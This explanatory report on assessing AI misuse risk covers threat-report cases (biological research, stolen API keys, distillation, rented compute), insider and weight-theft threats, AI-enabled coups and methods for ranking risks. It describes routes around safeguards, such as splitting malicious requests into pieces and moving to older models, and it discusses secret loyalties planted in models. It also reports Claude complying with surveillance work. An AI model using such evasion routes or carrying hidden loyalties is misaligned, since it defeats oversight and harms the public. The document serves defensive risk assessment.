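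In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of biological research that could serve medicine or weapons, which it believes no company had done before. In one case, a platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, many of them virologists linked to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. The platform later used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

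Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. In a third case, a customer of an access reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifier didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The classifier blocked little of the work in the last two cases, which concerned toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons.

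Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent biological threat. But they do show that people doing sensitive research go to some trouble to reach US models, and how they do it. Estimators can use the trials to judge how much a model helps, and these cases to judge who seeks that help and how they get access.

The provider can read a scientific question but often can't tell why the user is asking it. Sometimes it also can't go back and read the question later. The first platform, for example, reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers. Anthropic concludes that it will have to restrict its strongest biological capabilities to users whose identity and institution it has checked, and keep enough data to detect misuse. This would help against anonymous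 resellers but would be less useful against a real state laboratory with a defensible project, because someone at the company would still have to decide which laboratories to trust.

### Stolen and resold access

Customers often leave API keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, and criminals run automated searches for them. A stolen key is worth money, and it lets the thief use a model at the customer's expense while the activity appears to be the customer's. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. In a ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers used a key taken from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

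Resellers buy stolen keys, use them until they stop working, and sell cheap access to people who can't or don't want to buy it from the developer. Anthropic found one reseller whose customers paid for discounted access to Claude but got a different model, along with software that stole their real Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers.

Anthropic stresses that the criminals took these keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems. That matters for deciding who was at fault, but the scenario should still be on the register, because the developer's models were used to do the harm and only the developer can limit what a key can do.

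The provider usually can't see a key being stolen, because the theft happens on a customer's machine, but it can see when a customer service key from Lyon is being used to scan foreign government networks. Spending caps and rate limits reduce what a thief can do before someone notices, though rate limits do little against someone who needs only a few answers. A key that gives access to only one model is also worth less to a thief than one that gives access to all of them.

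Identity checks can make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require one when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks may not stop someone using a stolen key, because the key's owner may already have passed. The criminal group that attacked the AI vendors also mass-produced verified accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces, so passing a check is weaker evidence of identity than it may seem.

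### Copying a model through mass querying

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also do it without permission by sending a model millions of questions through false accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of this. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

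By September Anthropic had named seven companies and given figures for five. The last column shows each total divided by the length of the period. For Alibaba and Moonshot, this assumes that the activity ran throughout the three months.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
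| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot sent almost twice as many requests as DeepSeek in total, but DeepSeek sent over three times as many per day. A register that records only the totals, without the observation periods, will rank the two in the wrong order.

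A simple limit on each account won't stop distillation. Xiaomi spread its 400,000 requests over more than 1,500 accounts, or about 13 requests per account per day, which is fewer than many ordinary programmers send. The provider has to look across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and large numbers of near-identical prompts on one narrow skill. This is difficult when a reseller mixes the traffic with that of unrelated customers, as one network of more than 20,000 accounts did. The provider may also miss copying that doesn't require the copier to send any queries. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

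Anthropic has tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers often exploited, and now has Claude summarise its reasoning so that copied transcripts are less useful for training. These safeguards may shift misuse to other models. Zhipu gave up on Fable, a newer model with stronger cyber safeguards, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because its employees thought those two had weaker safeguards. The bird flu researcher also ended up using old models. An assessment limited to the newest model would miss both cases.

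These accusations deserve some caution. Fortune (2026) reported the February claims as allegations and briefly discussed how they relate to standard industry practice. Anthropic says it made its attributions with high confidence from network addresses, account data and sometimes other companies' observations, but outsiders can't examine most of that evidence. Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for US controls on chip exports, a policy it already supported. Some corroboration comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions, according to the policy journal Just Security.

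Distillation is partly a commercial dispute, but a misuse register should concentrate on the safety risk. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model. It also reports from its own research that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If that holds up, the harm depends on what the copier's customers can do with the new model, which the original developer can't see.

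### Rented compute

Someone with model weights can rent chips from a cloud company and run or train the model there. The weights may be stolen or distilled, but many capable models are free to download. The developer does not see this activity. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a Russia-based team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones and rented a separate machine to train a vision model on footage of combat in Ukraine. In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant stopped the design work but left the system running.

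A cloud provider sees who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not what the chips are computing, because customers expect it not to look. A thousand chips running for three weeks may well mean a training run, but the bill looks much the same for a model that predicts protein structures as for one that writes malware. The practical safeguard is therefore to check customers and ask what they want the compute for before renting them large amounts of it.

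US law now requires some of these checks, more because of China than because of misuse in general. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that took effect immediately. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of compute to companies from 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that overseas data centres serving such companies must identify their end users.

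The rule also restricts use by entities that provide access to more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is a small number for training a frontier model from scratch, but far more than a criminal group needs to fine-tune an existing model or run several copies of it. One server with eight H100s can run many of the models that are free to download.

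Other measures are voluntary or unfinished:

- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of chips much as it regulates their export. It passed the House in January 2026 but had not cleared the Senate by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.
- The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department without obliging them to, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).
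- Nvidia has told buyers that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

These measures all depend on where the customer comes from. The Commerce Department proposed broader identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies in 2024, but the November rule is about overseas data centres. A fraud ring in a friendly country could rent chips without triggering any of them. Frontier developers that rent out capacity or run fine-tuning jobs for customers would have to set their own checks for such cases.

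A provider can also know its customer without knowing who uses what it supplies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, and US authorities suspect it of diverting restricted chips to China. Its suppliers knew who Megaspeed was but needed to know who was using the chips, and AI developers have the same problem with resellers.

### What threat reports leave out

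Almost all of these cases come from companies that caught the misuse and chose to publish it. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Nine influence operations and five biological cases therefore don't show that influence operations are nearly twice as common. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's February report describes over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, and Anthropic observed over 12.1 million in two weeks of July. DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

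Careless actors are also more likely to be detected. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often less sophisticated. It found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one distillation case. This could be because the stronger safeguards work, because fewer abusers can get access, or because those who get through are harder to spot, and the evidence in the report isn't enough to tell which.

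Companies then choose what to disclose. A threat report advertises the model's power and the investigators' skill, and it can support a policy the company wants. Companies often omit details that would help outsiders judge the scale. According to CNA, OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were behind the two October operations. Admissions of failure are more convincing, because the company has little reason to invent them. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor but did worse when the actor broke the work into pieces. In another surveillance case, the company says, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention.

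The reports are still useful, because one confirmed case is enough to prove that a route exists, and the route then belongs on the register. To estimate how often people use it, an estimator also needs to know how many accounts the company searched, over what period and by what method. Anthropic came closer to providing this when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because that search covered a defined period and group, the company can repeat it and compare the results.

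Tips from outsiders can also help a developer estimate how many operations it has missed. Anthropic first learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from an investigative group, much as it had learned of the contractors' access to Mythos Preview from an outsider. Suppose a developer finds 40 operations in six months, and outsiders independently report 10, of which the developer had already found 6. It had found 60% of the operations that outsiders reported. If it found the same share of all operations, there were 40 / 0.6 ≈ 67 in total. The developer and the outsiders together know of 44, so about 23 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because an actor who hides well from the developer is likely to hide well from others.

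## How insiders can abuse a developer's compute, weights and internal models

Tips from outsiders are less useful for detecting misuse by insiders, because few people outside a developer know how its staff use its models. The models that staff use are often more capable than the public ones, and some never refuse a request. An assessor therefore has to treat these internal models as a separate source of risk.

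This risk can last for weeks or months before a launch. According to the public dates for Mythos Preview, people inside Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own for 42 days, from 24 February to 7 April 2026, while outsiders had no published test results to examine. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for even longer, about six months before launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. A quarterly review could miss a 42-day period entirely, so the developer needs to assess a model before staff get it as well as before the public does.

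Helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview existed alongside the standard version during training, and Anthropic used one in a trial that measured how much the model helps people with virology protocols. Anyone who used that version in the trial also had helpful-only access, so counting only permanent staff could understate how many people had that access.

A public model has many users who notice odd behaviour and researchers who attack its safeguards, while an internal model relies mostly on the company's own staff for both. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and which uses the company prohibits. It includes any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining the training systems, even if the public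 can use the same model. That scope seems right for misuse, because an employee whose copy of a public model can edit the training code can do things no customer can, such as sabotage the next model by poisoning its training data.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in April 2026, sort the evidence about insiders under three headings.

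| Factor | Question | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Could this person cause the harm and hide it? | Trials of how much the internal model adds to public ones; scores on tests of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking; how reliably the model refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Does this person want to cause it? | Background checks for high-risk roles; breaches of security rules, whatever the intent; number of people whose behaviour raised concern |
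| Opportunity | Could this person do it before anyone notices? | Number of people who can use the model, fine-tune it or read its weights; number with helpful-only access; coverage of the logs; results of tests that imitate an insider |

Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a developer can argue that it is safe by showing that one is missing. An argument from means gets weaker with every stronger model. An argument from opportunity depends on how well the safeguards withstood the latest attempt to get around them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but they are thinking mainly of AI models. Among human insiders, even excellent vetting can miss a foreign agent.

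The factors also aren't independent. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee with money or threats, supply expertise the employee lacks, and explain how to avoid the monitoring. Multiplying three small probabilities together will give a figure far too low for this case.

A scenario makes the scheme easier to judge. Suppose a security tester at a developer uses a helpful-only version of an unreleased model to look for flaws in web browsers. The tester finds ten, reports nine and sells the tenth to a criminal group.

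The tester needs little skill because the model provides most of the capability. The model is most useful to the tester before its release, because afterwards other people can use it to find and fix the same flaws. The tester passed a background check on joining but got into debt two years later, a motive that a single check at hiring would miss.

The usual indicators don't reveal the tester's opportunity for misuse. The count of people with helpful-only access is correct and the log is complete, but the tester's requests don't stand out because they are the assigned work. Someone else could catch the misuse by comparing the flaws in the model's output with those listed in the tester's reports. An assessor is unlikely to think of this safeguard without following one person through one job.

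Delaney and colleagues would send most of this material to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the monitoring would help someone evade it. That is sensible, but it leaves the public unable to judge whether a developer's programme against insider threats is any good.

### Theft of model weights

The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of stealing model weights. Several involve people, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting an agent hired. An insider can also exploit technical weaknesses, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. The experts' estimates varied widely for many of the methods that involve people, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

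RAND also defines five security levels (SL), according to which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual hackers, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
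| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Leading cyber powers that commit large resources to one target |

A company can reach SL2 without any real defence against its own staff, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 requires the company to give fewer people access to the weights, have several people approve sensitive actions, and use software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them. It also includes a risk register and attack exercises in which testers play the insider. An employee who works for a major intelligence agency is harder to stop than the disgruntled employee in the table, so a company that covers insiders at SL3 may still be vulnerable to spies.

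RAND's SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system where the weights are stored. This works because weights are much larger than the model's answers. Suppose a model's weights are 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the hardware allows only 1 megabyte per second, copying takes about 23 days, while the system can still send more than 100,000 words of text every second. The limit doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive, so SL4 also bans devices near the equipment.

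RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks anyone could download it. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in at the developer, so "insider" has to include partners who hold a copy of the weights.

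A criminal case at Google is documented in much more detail, although it concerned the technology for training and running models rather than weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The secrets covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office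 while he was in China promoting his company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that the judge had thrown out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding has appealed, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

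About 19 months passed between Ding's first upload and the download to his own computer, enough time for six quarterly reviews. A review that only checked who had access would have found nothing wrong, because Ding's job gave him access. Uploads to a personal account, undisclosed outside work and a badge used while its owner was abroad were better warning signs, but different departments normally hold these records. An insider programme is useful mainly because it brings them together. Prison may not be much of a deterrent if the likely sentence is under a year and a competitor or foreign government is willing to pay well.

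Know-how like that in Ding's files is even harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the methods behind AI models and notes that some of these methods can be passed on in a brief conversation. A register should list weights and methods separately, because a limit on outgoing data protects only the weights.

### Diversion of compute to unapproved work

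An insider can also misuse the weights without stealing them, by running unapproved jobs on the developer's own cluster.

There is little evidence from AI developers, but people have misused other large computers. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of computer time at two universities to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. Someone who doesn't pay for compute can profit even when it costs more than it earns, so an assessor shouldn't dismiss a scenario because it would lose money for a paying customer.

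Larger diversions of compute are more visible. An insider who took 1% of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips for 30 days would get 1,000 × 720 = 720,000 chip-hours. If each chip ran at 40% of its peak of about 10^15 operations per second, that would be about 10^24 operations, or 1% of the 10^26 threshold in California's frontier AI law. This is too little to train a leading model from scratch, but it could be enough for a great deal of fine-tuning, or to run many copies of an existing model for a month.

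Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than a large secret project. Training needs roughly 6 operations per active weight for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active weights on 100 million tokens of new text therefore takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, or about 42 chip-hours. The whole cluster supplies 72 million chip-hours a month. Comparing the chip-hours used with the jobs managers approved might reveal a large secret project, but would never reveal a job this small. The register needs separate entries for large diversions, which a developer can look for in usage records, and small fine-tuning jobs, which it can prevent only by controlling who can load the weights.

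Public disclosure would help expose only large misuses of compute. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish the share of internal inference (running models rather than training them) that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month. That could reveal a big shift towards internal use, but a secret project using 1% of the chips would be too small to notice in the average.

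A manager can also approve the job, and then the records will match. The safeguard in that case is a second approver who doesn't report to that manager and has to see what the job does, since a label such as "capability research" could cover nearly anything.

### Leaders who use models to gain power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), take the possibility of abuse by leaders furthest. They argue that coups have always needed many people's cooperation, because soldiers and officials can refuse to take part. AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove that obstacle in three ways:

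- Leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model. A chief executive might order AI researchers loyal to him to put one into the next generation of models. Those models could then pass it on to their successors, until some ended up in military systems.
- A few people could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or develop weapons.

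Exclusive access is the easiest of these for a misuse assessment to detect, because it starts with ordinary decisions about who may use a model and whether their use is logged. When a developer restricts a strong hacking model to ten people, the risk from staff falls and so does the number of people with access, which looks like an improvement. But if those ten are the chief executive and nine loyal colleagues, the risk from leaders has risen. The assessor therefore has to record who has access as well as how many people do, and check that at least one of them doesn't depend on the leader for their job.

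Abuse of this kind may not begin with bad intent. In one of Forethought's illustrations, some engineers want the AI system that will replace senior engineers to have ethical limits beyond obeying the law, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal, including some that could later help a coup. An assessor who waits for evidence of a plot would not record this decision, but a record made at the time of who rejected the limits, and why, might be very useful later.

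### Whether the assessment should cover leaders

The main reason to cover leaders is that they have the most access and the most power to waive safeguards. Forethought wants security that holds even against senior executives, and Anthropic's policy makes a similar recommendation for the industry. Controls on leaders are also useful even if every leader is honest, because an intruder who steals an executive's login or a criminal who blackmails an executive gets every exemption that executive has.

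The coup scenarios are speculative. Forethought concedes that all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than the AI of 2025, and that two also depend on governments or armies adopting it. It argues that preparation has to start early because the safeguards must be in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. This justifies cheap preparations, such as logging executives' use of internal models, but is a weaker argument for expensive ones because nobody knows how likely a coup is.

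A leader could also abuse access without superhuman AI. An executive could use a hacking model against a competitor, or have a model search customers' conversations for a journalist's sources. In December 2022 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, admitted that employees had done something similar, using TikTok data to track journalists while investigating leaks. A register could include such scenarios even if its authors reject the whole coup argument.

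Monitoring can also slow down research and make people feel distrusted. Delaney and colleagues limit their proposed statistics on flagged employees to what employment and privacy law allows. The people who monitor staff are also insiders with unusual access. The ByteDance employees, for example, reportedly worked in internal audit.

False alarms are another drawback of monitoring. Suppose 3,000 employees can use internal models and one of them is a thief. A monitoring system that flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest people will probably flag the thief, but also about 30 honest employees, so nearly everyone investigators question will be innocent. If only 50 people can read the weights and the system watches only them, it will flag an honest person about once every two reviews. The better response to the objection is therefore to reduce access first and then monitor the few people who still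 have it. Requiring two people to approve a transfer also avoids casting suspicion on anyone, because the rule applies to everyone. For the most sensitive jobs, Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government vetting programmes, which would replace some amateur judgement about whom to trust.

The hardest objection to answer is that the leaders who commission the assessment are among its subjects. They can narrow its scope, choose the assessor or ignore the result. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but gives three reasons to build them anyway. Some safeguards, such as government oversight, can't be removed by leaders acting alone. Others are harder to remove once they work smoothly and people understand why they exist. And some leaders may never consider seizing power if no clear opportunity arises.

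Of these reasons, only the one about government oversight deals directly with a determined leader. A chief executive can weaken an efficient, well-explained rule if everyone who enforces it reports to him. The developer should therefore at least send findings about leaders to outside directors or a regulator, and keep a copy of the access logs where executives can't delete them. Outside directors are less useful at a company whose chief executive controls the board. Government oversight isn't neutral either. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup. Spreading the evidence among several parties is probably the best available safeguard, because a leader would then have to win over or deceive all of them.

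### What the EU Code requires on insiders

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. They may use other means instead, and the European Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Commitment 6, on security, requires developers to protect their models and physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout a model's life, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Each developer sets a Security Goal that states which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the required measures depend on this goal and include protecting unreleased weights and guarding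 against insider threats. The Code's appendix on insiders covers people, as well as models that copy themselves or sabotage work. It calls for background checks on staff and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights.

The developer still has a lot of freedom in deciding which insiders its safeguards cover. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report said that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for its ASL-3 security standard, because stopping them would take more investment in security than the company had made so far, as Delaney and colleagues report. The Code may not require much more at present. Its signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art (*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025)), which may not stop a trained spy. Anthropic's candour is useful to an assessor, but an attacker outside the scope of a security standard still belongs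 on the risk register. The entry should show a residual risk close to the inherent risk, because the company has said that its safeguards weren't built to stop that person.

Commitment 6 also fits abuse by leaders poorly, because it is about unauthorised access. A chief executive who grants himself access to an unreleased model, or approves a large job on the company's cluster, may have all the authorisation the company's rules require. A developer that wants its assessment to cover such abuse first has to change those rules so that no one can approve their own access.

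## Estimating and ranking the risks

A register that covers customers, outsiders, staff and leaders can easily list a hundred risks, and a developer can't work on all of them at once. Methods for ranking them range from a grid that a team can fill out in an afternoon to simulations that take months of experts' time.

### Likelihood-by-severity matrices

With a risk matrix, assessors put each risk in one band for how often it might happen and another for how much harm it would do, then read the rating off a grid. This matrix is an invented but typical example.

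| Likelihood | Loss under $10 million | $10 million to $1 billion | Above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 a year | Medium | High | High |
| 0.1 to 0.5 a year | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 0.1 a year | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose scenario X is a theft of model weights that leads to a very destructive attack, with an annual likelihood of 0.09 and a loss of $20 billion. Scenario Y is a fraud run through stolen API keys, with an annual likelihood of 0.55 and a loss of $15 million. X is rated "medium" and Y is rated "high", so the developer would deal with Y first.

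Expected loss, which is yearly frequency times loss, gives the opposite order. It is 0.09 × $20 billion = $1.8 billion a year for X and 0.55 × $15 million = $8.25 million a year for Y, so X's is about 218 times as large. The 0.09 is a guess, but even if the true likelihood is ten times lower, X's expected loss is $180 million a year, about 22 times Y's. X ranks below Y only if its likelihood is below about 0.0004 a year, or once in 2,400 years, so estimators can disagree widely about that likelihood and still rank X first.

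The matrix misranks risks because its top severity band has no upper limit and its bottom likelihood band has no lower limit. Relabelling the bottom-right cell "high" would move X up, but it would also move up a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1.1 billion, which has an expected loss of $1,100 a year. That risk would then outrank a 0.4 chance of losing $900 million, which has an expected loss of $360 million.

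The risk analyst Tony Cox argued in 2008 that such errors are hard to avoid with any matrix. Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, lists Cox's main objections. A matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (less than 10% in Cox's example), and it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. When frequent harms are small and rare ones are large, the ratings can be worse than random.

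A small example shows how that last result is possible. Likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, and an entry is rated "medium" if one score is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. Every entry's two scores add up to 0.75. An entry with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 is "low" and has an expected loss of 0.14, while an entry with scores of 0.05 and 0.7 is "medium" and has an expected loss of 0.035. Every "low" entry has an expected loss of at least 0.125 and every "medium" entry has a smaller one, so ranking the entries at random would be more accurate.

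The blog Eight to Late (2009) calls the risk matrix "worse than useless" when frequent events tend to do little harm and rare events tend to do a lot. AI misuse fits this pattern rather well, since small frauds happen constantly and the worst scenarios on the risk register have never happened.

Talbot defends matrices on the grounds that they present complex data concisely and produce timely results in a workshop, although inexperienced or biased people can get misleading ratings from them. In a later reply, Talbot adds that Cox's paper defined its example scales poorly. Vague scales do cause trouble, but the matrix puts X and Y in the wrong order even though their bands are exact.

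Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's concern on real data about infections from tainted blood, where the more frequent harms are also the milder ones. They confirmed the problem but found its practical scope limited, and they would keep matrices as an aid to discussion. This is some reassurance for fields with good records, but assessors of AI misuse don't have comparable data to check their ratings against. They may also make the matrix worse by avoiding its extreme bands. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, describes a review of 30 oil-industry papers that promote matrices as best practice, and lists this tendency, called centring bias, among the known flaws.

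Making every band cover the same multiple partly solves this problem. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, uses likelihood bands that each represent a range five times greater than the one before. Suppose a developer makes each band cover a factor of ten, numbers the bands, and scores each risk by adding its likelihood and loss band numbers. If likelihoods from 0.01 to 0.1 are band 2 and losses from $10 billion to $100 billion are band 4, X scores 6. Y scores 4, from band 3 for likelihood and band 1 for loss. Each extra point means roughly ten times the expected loss. A lead of two points guarantees that the risks are in the right order, but a lead of one doesn't. This method takes no longer than an ordinary matrix and avoids its worst mistakes.

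EU rules don't require numerical estimates. Measure 3.4 of the Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using at least state-of-the-art methods. They may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. A matrix containing only words, such as "unlikely" and "high", is acceptable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. A developer could therefore use an accepted format and still rank a smaller risk above a larger one. If the matrix contained only words, an outside reader couldn't show that the order was wrong, because there would be no numbers to multiply.

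### Expected loss

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break expected loss into three numbers for each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Assessors calculate the expected annual harm with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. For example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $1 million of harm per success come to $20 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total is $45 million, so AI adds $25 million.

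For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public API access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. The estimate uses a baseline of $500 billion for yearly cybercrime damage worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. All the results scale with the baseline, so the estimate ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion across that interval. The choice of data matters even more, since victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

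About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing. Defenders can use AI against these too, but the model leaves this out. If defence cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues say that they assumed the figures for individual kinds of attack and fitted them to add up to the baseline. Their only strong claim is that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm across the whole range of the baseline. They seem right to claim no more than that with so rough a model. They gave no number for biological weapons because they judged the evidence too thin.

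### Simulated distributions

A single figure doesn't show how unsure the estimators were. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses ranges instead. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, using the method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

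Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues split the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. They assume that an attacker has to succeed at every step, so they multiply the chances of success at each step.

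Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the numbers for one scenario, ransomware against a small company, and nine took part. For each number, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed the results in a workshop and revised their estimates. Each expert had to estimate ten numbers at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 sets of estimates. Doing this for every scenario would have taken too long, so for the other eight scenarios the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers.

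The capability levels came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated how well attackers would do with a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The hardest task a new model solves then determines which estimates to use.

The weak point is the step from solving a task to succeeding in a real attack. No objective data connect the two, so this step depends on expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot, defends this reliance by noting that US nuclear regulators also use expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

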